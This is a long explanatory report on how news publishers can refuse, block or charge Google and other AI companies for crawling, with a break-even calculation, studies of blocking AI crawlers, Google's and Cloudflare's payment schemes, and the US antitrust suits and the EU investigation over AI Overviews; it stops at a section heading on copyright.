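Publishers gained a simpler way to refuse training, and each refusal will apply to four companies at once. This helps small sites most, because their owners are least likely to keep a list of crawlers up to date. It adds little for a large newspaper that already refuses GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended.

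The rules put smaller AI companies at the greatest disadvantage. Lee and Becker had complained in July that shared crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage. Under Disallow AI Training, Cloudflare now blocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, while Googlebot still copies every article in full on the strength of Google's promise. Cloudflare can block the training crawlers because OpenAI and Anthropic separated their crawlers, as Cloudflare had asked Google to do.

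## Blocking Google entirely or charging it for AI use

A publisher that doesn't trust Google to follow its instructions can still block Googlebot, but it would lose its place in search. In July 2026, executives at several large publishers said they might do so. No such block was known by early December, and blocking would probably still cost most companies more than it brought in. Google has begun paying some publishers when their work contributes to AI answers, at rates that it sets and doesn't publish.

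### The threats of July 2026

The most definite threat came from USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, which owns USA Today and more than 200 other American news titles. Its chief executive, Mike Reed, told the trade magazine Adweek that the company could remove its sites from Google's results within six to twelve months, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Niemożliwe staje się możliwe?* (2026). Reed had not made a final decision and did not say which sites would be removed. AI companies that pay for content, such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, would keep their access. Reed argued that visits from Google are losing value, and that at some point the articles will be worth more as leverage in licensing talks.

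On 21 July, Bruell reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers* that Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters were also reconsidering how, or whether, to work with Google. Their positions differed widely, according to PPC Land. Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., which publishes People and Better Homes & Gardens, said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". Reuters, which earns much of its money from business customers, was considering a block only for its consumer news site. Staff at Politico had discussed a registration wall, which would make readers log in to see free articles and so keep out Google and other bots. The Economist said that leaving Google wasn't part of its discussions.

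The Journal corrected its traffic figures the next day, changing Business Insider's reported loss of Google visits over the year from more than 85 percent to 31 percent. Some of the early reaction to the article was therefore based on wrong numbers.

Vogel was more cautious two weeks later, telling investors on 4 August that People Inc. was "clearly not turning this off now" because the visits Google still sends make the exchange worthwhile. *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google supplied about 21 percent of the traffic to the company's 19 core brands, down from roughly two-thirds at its peak. Vogel said the company wanted a fair price for its content and would keep the option of blocking.

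| Publisher | Position in summer 2026 | Latest known situation |
|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | Could leave Google within 6 to 12 months if search traffic keeps falling and Google doesn't pay | Refuses Google-Extended, admits Googlebot |
| People Inc. | Would block Google if the visits stopped being worth it | Admits Googlebot and allows Google-Extended |
| Reuters | Weighing a block for its consumer news site | Refuses Google-Extended, admits Googlebot |
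| Politico | Staff discussed a registration wall | Admits Googlebot and allows Google-Extended |

The last column draws on Exploding Topics' *Publishers move to block Google crawlers as AI search surges*, an undated survey that appeared after the Journal's article. It found no major outlet fully blocking Google. Reed's timeline of six to twelve months ends between January and July 2027, so USA Today Co. has not missed its deadline.

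The case for a full block has changed since these executives spoke. Vogel complained in August that People Inc. could not refuse Google's AI products without leaving search, but about four weeks later Google opened the Search Console opt-out to sites worldwide. For a publisher that uses both the opt-out and Google-Extended, a full block adds little control over AI, except that the publisher no longer has to trust Google to honor those settings. A full block puts more pressure on Google, but the publisher loses far more by using it.

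### Blocking every bot except the useful ones

Several of the same companies have become much stricter with other crawlers. Reuters and Time began blocking AI bots by default in May 2026 and now admit only those on an approved list, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The Atlantic had done the same in late 2025 and People Inc. in early 2026. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, followed in November, according to *Dow Jones Blocks AI Bots by Default* (White, 2026).

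Publishers usually list the crawlers they want to block, which works only for crawlers they have heard of. When People Inc. switched to a list of crawlers it allows, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. This change can also block software that a publisher needs. People Inc. broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the email services check links before sending emails.

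Reuters admits a bot if its operator pays for a licence or if the bot sends readers, helps the site function or helps it earn money. It admits Google, some bots from Amazon, Bing and Yahoo, and the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. Time's list has about 70 bots, including crawlers from the large AI companies.

Reuters sets its rules in robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, found that 30 percent of AI scraping in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt instructions. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. argues that imperfect blocks are still worthwhile because they make scraping more expensive. A scraper may have to pay to route its requests through household internet connections so that it looks like a reader, and at some point a licence becomes cheaper. Alphonse Hardel, who runs licensing at Reuters, says this approach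 has helped bring AI companies into negotiations, and Reuters has deals with Microsoft and Meta. Hardel adds that serving fewer bots saves nearly enough money to pay for the blocking software.

Reuters also says that its traffic has not fallen, but it spent two years working out which bots it could block without losing income. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* doubts that smaller publishers can copy the strategy, since Reuters already had a newswire business and signed licences. A local newspaper can block the same bots and get no offers to negotiate.

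Default blocking has little effect on Google as long as Googlebot is on the approved list. It may even help Google, because Google then gets free access to articles that its competitors have to pay for or do without.

### The sum a publisher has to do

An invented example shows why publishers keep making an exception for Google. Suppose a newspaper earns $100,000 a month from readers who arrive through Google, including advertising and the subscriptions some of them buy. If it blocks Googlebot, it loses that income but recovers part of it:

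- A fifth of those readers come back directly, by typing the address or opening the app. That restores $20,000.
- Some people subscribe because they can no longer get the newspaper's reporting from Google's answers. That brings in $5,000.
- An AI company pays $15,000 for articles that Google doesn't have.

The newspaper recovers $40,000 a month, leaving it $60,000 a month worse off. The table repeats the calculation for lower levels of search income, still assuming that direct readers restore a fifth of that income and that new subscriptions and licences bring in $20,000.

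| Monthly income from Google visits | Restored by direct readers | New subscriptions and licences | Result of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 loss |
| $75,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 loss |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 loss |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | No change |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 gain |

The break-even point is the new income ($20,000) divided by the share of Google readers who don't come back (0.8), which is $25,000. The newspaper therefore earns more by staying until its Google income has fallen by three-quarters, to that amount. Semrush estimates that USA Today's search visits from Google in the United States fell 18 percent in the year to June 2026, or 28 percent when it compares twelve-month averages. If the newspaper's Google income fell 18 percent a year, it would reach the break-even point in seven years.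 At 28 percent a year, it would take a little over four.

The licence fee has the largest effect on this calculation. If it were $75,000 a month instead of $15,000, the newspaper could block Google immediately without losing money. That explains why Reed and Vogel both talk about payment, and why companies that depend less on search advertising are more willing to consider leaving. Publishers with strong subscription businesses told Digiday much the same, while an executive at a medium-sized title said the company was in no position to block Google (Digiday's *Threatening to quit Google’s crawlers is just publishers’ new hope*).

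The sum leaves out some benefits that are hard to price. Some people who first discover a newspaper through search will subscribe years later. On the other side, a publisher may value predictable terms. Marek Twaróg, editor-in-chief at the publisher Polska Press, welcomed the USA Today plan for that reason, writing that it is better to earn less on terms one can rely on.

A publisher could also block Google temporarily to pressure it into paying. Without a licence during the block, the newspaper in the example would lose $75,000 a month, or $450,000 over six months. If Google then agreed to pay $15,000 a month, the newspaper would need two and a half years to recover the money. If the chance of a deal were only one in three, the deal would have to last seven and a half years for the attempt to break even on average, even assuming that Google immediately restored the newspaper's old rankings.

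Companies with many titles could test more cheaply how leaving Google would affect their income. USA Today Co., for example, could remove a handful of its local newspapers from Google and compare their income with that of similar titles that stayed. This would replace most of the guesses above with measurements, though it would put little pressure on Google.

### When rivals have the same story

The value of a licence depends on whether Google can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose five local outlets report that a swimming pool is closing and each gets 1,000 visits from Google. If one blocks Googlebot, Google can write its AI Overview from the other four, and few readers will notice any difference. That outlet loses 1,000 visits, and the others could get up to 1,250 each. If all five blocked Google, it would have nothing to summarise, but an outlet that stayed after the other four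 left could get up to 5,000 visits.

While Reed was considering taking USA Today Co. off Google, the company's director of search product, Zack Zerndt, told Digiday that other publishers were "pulling out in certain areas" of search and that the team was looking for places to take over.

Even if Reuters blocked Google from its own site, many of its stories would presumably remain available to Google on the sites of other news organisations that buy its reporting.

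Reddit has a stronger bargaining position because its discussions don't exist anywhere else. Bruell reports that Reddit has discussed cutting off Google's use of its content for AI, while the two companies negotiate over renewing a licence worth $60 million a year. A newspaper's investigations are exclusive too, but usually only until other outlets report the findings.

Publishers have much more power as a group than individually. An analysis published by Brookings argues that AI systems need a continuous supply of good human work, and that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use. The SPUR coalition, which had 36 members by June 2026, is developing common standards for licensing and protecting content, though this falls far short of jointly blocking Google.

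### Two attempts in 2014

Axel Springer, the German publisher that now owns Politico, restricted Google's access to its content in 2014 to try to get licence fees. According to Digiday, its referrals collapsed and it gave in within two weeks. Google therefore has some reason to doubt that publishers will carry out such threats.

In 2014, Google closed Google News in Spain rather than pay publishers there for links. Most estimates put Spanish publishers' loss of traffic at around 20 percent, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Those publishers still appeared in ordinary Google search, so a publisher that blocked Googlebot would probably lose much more traffic.

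During both episodes, Google was sending publishers far more readers than it does now, and neither publisher group could point to AI answers as a reason to stay away, so both were further from the break-even point in the sum above. But leaving today would still mean giving up most publishers' largest single source of new readers.

### Studies of publishers that blocked AI crawlers

No large publisher has blocked Googlebot recently, so no study has measured the effect. Researchers have instead studied publishers that blocked AI crawlers but stayed in search results.

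Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* is the most careful study, and it found the 7 percent fall in visits mentioned earlier. Its main sample is 30 newspaper publishers, of which 24 blocked at least one AI crawler. Zhao and Berman compared each publisher's weekly visits before and after the block with those of publishers that had not blocked yet or never did. They used only data from before May 2024 so that AI Overviews would not affect the result. The 7 percent figure is based on Similarweb's estimates of visits. Semrush's estimates and a panel of people's actual browsing showed similar falls, but the margins of error for both included zero.

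The result applies mainly to large publishers, since visits did not fall among sites ranked 101st to 500th. The estimates stay negative over longer periods, but after about 20 weeks the margin of error is too wide to rule out chance.

Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the publishers that blocked them less often, so fewer readers remembered to visit those publishers. A fall of 7 percent in six weeks seems too fast for this explanation, because chatbots sent publishers very few readers before May 2024, and a new line in robots.txt does not remove a newspaper from a model that has already trained on it. The researchers did check several other explanations. Falling traffic did not predict which publishers would block, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt at the time. A publisher could still have changed something else that month that robots.txt would not show, such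 as its paywall.

PPC Land also cites a fall of 23 percent, which comes from an earlier version of the same paper. The two figures are therefore not independent evidence, though PPC Land presents them as coming from separate studies.

Zhao and Berman are business-school academics. Three other recent studies come from people who run or work for companies that sell services connected with online visibility. These people gain if publishers worry about being absent from AI answers.

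One of these companies is Five Blocks, a reputation-management firm. In *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions*, its founder, Michelson (2026), presented a study in November that compares 44 news sites' blocking policies with their visibility in eight AI engines. Michelson concludes that the rules often fail to produce the results publishers expect, and that other sources fill the gap when a newspaper's reporting is missing. The second point supports the argument about rivals. But the study measures visibility, which brings in money only if people click or an AI company pays. It also compares different sites at one point in time, and sites that block crawlers may differ from those that don't in size, subject and fame, all of which affect how often AI engines cite them.

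BuzzStream, which sells software for digital public relations, matched publishers' robots.txt files with a commercial database of AI citations. Its *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* reports that about 70 percent of ChatGPT's news citations came from sites that block the crawlers OpenAI uses to fetch current pages. This result is more relevant than the figures for training crawlers, which play no part in citation. ChatGPT may have ignored the blocks or found the articles through another company's index. Blocking could still reduce a site's citations, because if most of the leading news sites block these crawlers, they can account for most citations even if each one is cited less often than it would be otherwise.

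Goodie, which sells AI visibility services, examined 31 million citations from 11 AI products and the robots.txt files of 105 news publishers. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) reports that blocking works against companies that respect it but not against Grok, DeepSeek or AI Overviews, which together produced about half of the news citations. AI Overviews has gained a working opt-out since the report was published in July.

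An independent test of eight chatbots by the Columbia Journalism Review also found that some of them retrieved articles from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. Companies had published crawler names for only five of the eight, so publishers could not block the other three by name.

These studies suggest that blocking AI crawlers keeps articles out of some AI products and reduces large publishers' traffic only slightly, if at all. They are a poor guide to the effects of blocking Googlebot, which would reduce traffic much more.

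### What Google pays for

Instead of blocking Google, a publisher can try to charge it. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reports that Google told UK lawmakers it was willing to pay for access to content but not for training, and that it would not accept that AI Overviews use journalism in a way that calls for payment. Its actual deals do not fit this position neatly. The table compares them with the schemes that run through Cloudflare.

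| Scheme | Recipients | Use covered | Basis of payment | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's licence with Reddit | Reddit | AI training | Negotiated sum of $60 million a year | Terms of any renewal |
| Google's deals with news publishers | More than 200 publishers | AI use of their content | Apparently agreed with each publisher | Fees, most recipients and exact rights |
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Publishers in the trial | Significant contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini answers | Google's judgment of each contribution's value | Rates, formula and number of participants |
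| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Site owners in a private trial | Each request by a crawler | Flat price per request | Which AI companies pay, and how much in total |
| Ceramic, through Cloudflare | Site owners who join | Appearing in Ceramic's search results | Payment per query | The rate |
| You.com, through Cloudflare | Owners of premium content | An agent's access to a particular item | Payment on demand | Prices and number of buyers |

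Reddit's licence shows that Google has paid to train AI on content it could not easily replace. Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's revenue. In one quarter, Reddit earned $36 million from data licences, including deals with other companies, and $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land.

Google was slower to pay newspapers. By July 2025 it had deals with Reddit and the Associated Press and was planning a trial with about 20 national news organisations, according to PYMNTS's *Google Wants to Recruit News Outlets for AI Licensing Project*. A year later it was paying more than 200 publishers for access to content for AI use.

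In June 2026 Google reportedly asked publishers in its programme for wider rights over their content, possibly including the right to train AI on it. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) dates the news to 26 June. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, Google plans to end the scheme that pays publishers an annual fee for appearing in Google News, so publishers that refused would eventually lose that fee. Google responded that it had been expanding its partnerships with "a wide range of publishers" as people's news preferences changed.

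If the report is right, Google is asking for training rights in contracts that carry a fee, while saying that it doesn't pay for training. A publisher that can refuse Google-Extended has something to sell, since Google has promised not to train on its articles without permission. The planned end of the Google News fee weakens that position, because the publisher may have to grant the new rights just to maintain its income.

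### The AI contribution pilot

Google is also testing payments that depend on how its AI uses a page. Search specialists noticed the "AI contribution pilot" in Search Console in April 2026, and Digiday obtained its help document in September. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the document at length. A publisher accepts the terms, enters its bank details and sees its monthly earnings. It can leave at any time.

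Google pays for a page if it "contributes significantly" to an answer while the model is producing that answer. Google doesn't pay for pages it uses only to confirm a fact afterward, or for links it adds to the finished answer. A newspaper could therefore appear as a source under an AI Overview and earn nothing, or earn money from an answer that doesn't link to it if Google's system determines that its article shaped the text.

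This scheme is closer to what publishers have asked for than a flat fee is. It also appears to contradict Google's position that it should not have to pay to use content in AI Overviews, although Google describes the scheme as an early trial to learn how to reward good content. Critics told Digiday that the scheme looks more like legal cover than a serious payment.

Publishers can't tell who is right because they see only the total. Google decides what counts as significant, measures it and sets the price, and a newspaper that thinks it has earned too little has no figures of its own to check against. The earlier estimate from Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough benchmark. If AI Overviews cost websites $4.60 in advertising revenue per 1,000 searches on which they appear, then to compensate them Google would have to pay about half a cent per AI Overview, divided among all the sites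 that lost visits. A publisher could compare its earnings with that rate only if Google also told it how many answers it had contributed to.

The pilot also gives publishers a reason not to use the Search Console opt-out. A site that refuses grounding can't contribute to AI Overviews and so presumably can't earn from them. The CMA's rules allow Google to offer such inducements.

### Charging through Cloudflare

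Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), a publisher sets one price per request for its whole domain, and AI crawlers must pay it to get access. Site owners can therefore charge a crawler instead of blocking it or admitting it free.

A year later Cloudflare itself called crawling "a crude measure of value". Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. A page fetched once and cited in 1,000 answers would earn one cent at a hypothetical price of one cent per crawl, but $1 at a tenth of a cent per use. Cloudflare also estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, so AI companies paying per crawl would mostly be paying for unchanged pages.

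In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore began turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, in which AI companies bring their own payment models and Cloudflare offers these to its customers. Ceramic, a search company, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. It also shows them which queries led to their content and how their pages ranked, which is more than Google's pilot offers. You.com lets AI agents buy single pieces of premium content as they need them.

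Parallel, a start-up run by Parag Agrawal, is trying a more ambitious approach with Index, a product that ties payment to the value of an agent's work and how much each source contributed to it. Fortune points out that it is difficult to estimate which sources mattered most to an answer. Google's pilot faces the same problem, and no outsider has tested how well either company solves it.

*AI is eating your journalism* (Kunova, 2026) lists 11 tools that publishers can use to control AI access or charge for it. For a small newspaper, the time spent on these tools may be worth more than the money they bring in. Search Engine Journal notes that the money available is small compared with income from search.

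Conroy calls Pay Per Use an experiment, and its named partners are much smaller than Google. A publisher could enforce a price set through Cloudflare against Google only if it were willing to block Googlebot for not paying, and blocking it would lead to the $60,000 monthly loss in the example.

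## Court cases and competition investigations

Few publishers can afford to block Google, so several have asked courts and competition authorities to make it change its terms. American publishers have lost so far. In 2026 Judge Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search, dismissed three suits over its use of publishers' content in AI. The European Commission has been investigating Google under a law that can treat unfair terms as an abuse in themselves. None of these cases settles whether an AI Overview infringes copyright.

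### What Penske accused Google of

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google in Washington in September 2025. Chegg had brought a similar suit earlier that year. Penske mainly argued that Google makes publishers provide content in exchange for search traffic. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Penske said Google demands snippets for its results pages and articles for training Gemini and grounding AI Overviews.

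PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* describes Penske's case as a claim that Google broke an exchange of content for visits by demanding to use the content for AI as well and sending fewer readers back.

Penske said that by the end of 2024, its income from affiliate links, which pay a publisher when readers buy something, had fallen by more than a third from its peak. AI Overviews had been available in the United States for only about seven months by then, so other causes may have contributed. Penske also said that leaving search would be "devastating" (Tobitt, 2026, *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*).

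Antitrust lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, in which a company with market power trades only if the other side also gives it something else. John Mark Newman, a law professor at the University of Memphis, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Penske was partly drawing on history. In a 1965 Supreme Court case, for example, a large food company bought a maker of dried onion and garlic. Food processors that wanted to sell to the company then had a reason to buy their seasoning from it too, even if a competitor's was better.

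Penske also accused Google of tying (forcing buyers of one product to take another) and of illegally maintaining its search monopoly. It relied on sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Section 1 covers agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 covers monopolising a market, which a company can do alone.

### Google's defences

In November 2025, Google asked Mehta to dismiss the case, and it asked again in January 2026 after Penske amended its complaint. *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reports that one of Google's arguments was that neither Penske nor Chegg had alleged the agreement that a claim of reciprocal dealing requires.

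Google also argued that "Online Publishing", the market Penske accused it of trying to monopolise, was implausibly broad, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). A court has to know which companies compete in a market before it can tell whether one of them is close to controlling it, and a market that includes everything published online has an enormous number of competitors.

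In January Google described AI Overviews as a lawful improvement to its product, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al* reports that Google also called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms. This is a strong defence in the United States, where even a monopolist can usually choose whom it trades with and on what terms. Courts have made rare exceptions, including one for a monopolist that ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor. This may be partly why Penske so heavily emphasised the old exchange with Google.

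### The local newspapers' case

In March 2026, while Penske was waiting for a decision, Mehta dismissed a suit by two local newspaper companies. Helena World Chronicle runs two news sites in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers runs 22 from Mississippi. In his opinion, *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al* (US District Court for the District of Columbia), Mehta explains in detail why federal antitrust law is a poor fit for the publishers' complaint.

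At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Mehta therefore accepted that Google supplies 95 percent of the visits that search engines send to publishers. DuckDuckGo and Brave, Emmerich's next largest sources of search visits, supplied 0.17 and 0.15 percent. The newspapers still lost, so better evidence that they depend on Google would not have changed the result in this case.

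One obstacle for the newspapers was standing, which requires antitrust plaintiffs to show that they suffered their loss in the market where competition fell. The newspapers said they supply Google with content, and that rival search engines would have offered them better terms in a competitive market. Mehta replied that any loss of competition was among search engines, while the newspapers had lost money as publishers. Courts generally treat a supplier's loss of this kind as too indirect for standing.

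The newspapers also described themselves as customers who buy search traffic, but Mehta found no sign of a purchase. Google crawls as much of the web as it can and generally pays nobody for it, and the newspapers make their pages available in the hope that people will click. Mehta added that if the newspapers sold content in return for traffic, the traffic was their payment, so they could not also be buying it.

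They tried to describe the tie in more than one way. Mehta considered three versions:

| What Google supposedly tied to search traffic | Mehta's objection |
|---|---|
| News content for republishing and AI training | Publishers supply this to Google and don't buy it |
| AI Overviews | They are part of Search and not a separate product |
| Gemini | It may be a separate product, but publishers don't buy it either |

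Mehta applied a demand test to AI Overviews, under which two things are separate products if enough customers want them separately for a company to sell them that way efficiently. He found it hard to imagine demand for one type of Google result apart from demand for Google Search. If AI Overviews were a separate product, every other kind of search result might be one too.

That reasoning is open to question, because some people want Search without the overviews and the UK's regulator, applying a different law, treats Google's generative AI as a separate product from Search. But the newspapers had done little more than assert that the products were separate, and they would also have had to explain in what sense publishers buy AI Overviews.

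The newspapers' claim that Google was monopolising online news failed because of how they calculated its market share. They put the share at 66 percent by counting all visits to Google and YouTube, 767.8 billion in a year, as visits to news sites. Mehta called this "utterly fanciful" because it included people looking for old music videos. The newspapers answered that Google would still dominate after a correction, but that depends on how many visits to each site were for news. If 5 percent of visits to Google and YouTube were for news, and half of visits to the other sites on the newspapers' list were, Google's share would be about 16 percent.

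### Harm to Google's rivals

In a footnote to his opinion, Mehta addressed whether Google's terms hurt its competitors, which is the question that matters most to an antitrust court. Google's demand for publishers' content could hurt competitors if it kept them from getting the same content. Mehta wrote that nobody had alleged this, and that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire the same news just as Google does.

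This is probably right for search engines, but less so for AI companies. Many sites block OpenAI's crawlers but not Googlebot, so a future plaintiff could argue that Google is using its search monopoly to gain an advantage in AI.

One difficulty with the argument is that publishers themselves cause the shortage by blocking Google's rivals. They could reply that they would block Google's AI too if it had a separate crawler. An AI company would be a more natural plaintiff, since it would be the competitor harmed.

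In *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (April 2026), The Capitol Forum judged that the newspapers' defeat was not a "death knell" for Penske. The newspapers had called the exchange of traffic for content a tie, and Mehta had answered that it looked more like a sale conditional on a reciprocal supply. Penske had called it reciprocal dealing from the start, an important claim that the newspapers had not made.

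### The August hearing

Penske Media asked for a hearing on the cover of its February reply to Google, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026). Mehta turned down a later request in May as "unnecessary" but left open the possibility of scheduling a hearing when he is ready to consider the motions, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026).

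At the hearing in August, Mehta said the situation with AI Overviews "seems really unfair", according to Montti. Mehta dismissed the case five weeks later.

The Sherman Act prohibits certain ways of restraining or eliminating competition, and a large company can treat its suppliers unfairly without doing either. Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google's monopoly is illegal does not help a plaintiff much, because it concerned the contracts through which Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Publishers lose visits because Google answers questions on its own page, which it could do without those contracts.

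Publishers can object that Google's monopoly leaves them no choice. If there were four search engines of equal size, a newspaper could block the one with the worst terms and lose a quarter of its search visits instead of nearly all. Mehta accepted in the newspapers' case that this harm is real but found it too indirect for an antitrust claim. Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, describes this as a gap between concerns about monopoly power and what federal law covers.

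### Why Mehta dismissed the suits

On 30 September Mehta dismissed Penske's and Chegg's complaints. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) summarises the outcome for each type of claim. The middle column of the table below gives the usual legal requirements.

| Claim | What a plaintiff has to allege | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | An agreement to trade one thing for another, which the stronger side forced on the weaker | No agreement |
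| Tying | Two separate products, one of which the seller forces on buyers of the other | No separate products |
| Attempted monopolisation | A defined market, conduct that excludes competitors, intent to monopolise and a real chance of success | Market too vaguely defined |
| State-law claims | Varies by state | Dismissed without a decision on their merits |

The lack of an agreement with Google hurt the publishers' case most. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* that Mehta looked for negotiated terms, commitments or messages showing that both sides had consented, and found none in the complaints. Google had never promised Penske any amount of traffic. Penske expected visits, and Rao reports that Mehta wrote that this "is simply how a general search engine works". Tobitt reports that Mehta also found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero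 for crawling.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Mehta had to require one. Google has so much power over publishers that it doesn't need to negotiate with them, which leaves them without an agreement to show. Oddly, a smaller search engine that had to sign contracts with newspapers would be easier to sue over the same terms. Section 2 does not require an agreement, but Penske's claim of attempted monopolisation under that section needed a more clearly defined market.

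The word "voluntarily" is harder to accept, because a publisher can legally consent to crawling and still have no sensible alternative. The UK's regulator could act on that lack of an alternative, while Judge Mehta needed a contract or something like one before he could act.

Mehta took the publishers' losses seriously and described Google as taking and repurposing content "without compensation". But Abu-Fadel reports that Mehta held that antitrust law can't replace lawmakers' power to deal with the economic harm innovation may cause. Better click studies would not have changed the outcome, because Mehta had already assumed the alleged losses were real.

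Mehta decided only that these particular complaints did not describe an antitrust violation. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) overstates the decision by reporting that Mehta said antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories. A publisher with a written contract, or an AI company that Google had shut out, would bring a different case. Penske and Chegg could appeal, usually within 30 days. They may also be able to bring their state-law claims in state courts, because Mehta did not decide those claims.

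### The control that Mehta declined to order in 2025

Publishers had hoped the US government's search monopoly case would let them keep their content out of Google's AI products. After winning the case in 2024, the government asked Judge Mehta for remedies that included requiring Google to give publishers this choice. Mehta rejected that remedy on 2 September 2025 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), noting that no publisher had testified.

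The missing testimony was a serious weakness. A remedy in a monopoly case is supposed to restore competition in the market that the company monopolised, which here was search and search advertising. The government therefore had to show that giving publishers control would increase competition among search engines. A newspaper executive could have described publishers' dependence on Google, but the government would have needed further evidence that an opt-out would help a rival such as Bing. An opt-out might have helped Bing if publishers had withdrawn their articles from Google's AI and licensed them exclusively to Microsoft.

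The judgment also made it harder for publishers to present AI Overviews as a product that Google had tied to Search. In it, Mehta found that AI Overviews are a search feature built on a version of Gemini, and that the Gemini app is a separate chatbot. He cited those findings in March 2026 to explain why AI Overviews and Gemini are different.

After the September 2026 ruling, Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, complained that publishers had raised the harm in the government's case without success and then "brought it directly to the courts", which dismissed it too.

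Both sides have appealed in the government's case against Google, and in October 2026 they jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google overturned the monopoly ruling, publishers would lose the finding that their own suits relied on. If the government won stronger remedies, more competition in search might eventually give publishers an alternative to Google. But neither result would by itself give them control over AI Overviews.

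### The European Commission's investigation

EU law gives publishers a better chance, because unfairness can be part of the offence. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position and lists "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse. Article 102 also covers what a dominant company does on its own, so the Commission doesn't need to find an agreement, which Penske's case lacked.

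The Commission is looking into two possible abuses:

- **Unfair terms for publishers.** Google may be using their pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse and keep their place in search.
- **An advantage over other AI developers.** Google may be giving itself access to content that its competitors can't get on similar terms. This part includes YouTube, where Google can train on videos while its rules forbid other companies to do so.

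The second concern resembles the one Mehta said nobody had raised in the local newspapers' case. The Commission can pursue it without waiting for a competitor to sue.

The Commission still has to show that Google is dominant and that its terms are unfair. Dominance should be easier to show, since the Commission has found Google dominant in search before and the EU's courts have agreed. To judge whether terms are unfair, those courts have asked whether a dominant company demands more than it needs to provide its service, and whether the demand places too great a burden on the other party.

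The result of this test depends on how Google uses the pages that Googlebot collects. Google has to index pages to run a search engine, but it doesn't have to train the Gemini assistant on them, so a demand to use them for training would be hard to justify. AI Overviews are a less clear case, because Google says that they are part of Search. The more closely it combines the two, the more easily it can claim that it needs the pages for both.

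Google has weakened the case against it since the investigation opened by adding the Search Console opt-out. In the latest known step, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due on 28 August 2026, so the setting's existence alone evidently did not satisfy it. If the Commission decides that the opt-out works, it could still fine Google for the two years or so when European publishers had none, but it would have less reason to order a change.

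The Commission can end the case by accepting binding commitments from Google. An obvious offer would be to keep the opt-out and add control over individual pages. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can order Google to stop and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Requiring Google to pay publishers would be more difficult, because the Commission would have to decide what an article's contribution to an AI answer is worth, or make Google negotiate with thousands of publishers. The Commission has no deadline, and it took almost seven years to reach a decision in its case about Google's shopping results.

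In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, mainly for breaking commitments about how it would negotiate with news publishers. It found that Google had trained its Bard chatbot, now Gemini, on publishers' content without telling them. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how Google displayed their content elsewhere. The decision shows that a regulator can treat the lack of a separate way to refuse AI training as an offence, but it is a limited precedent for other countries because the authority could act only on the commitments Google had already made in France.

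### What a copyright claim would have to prove

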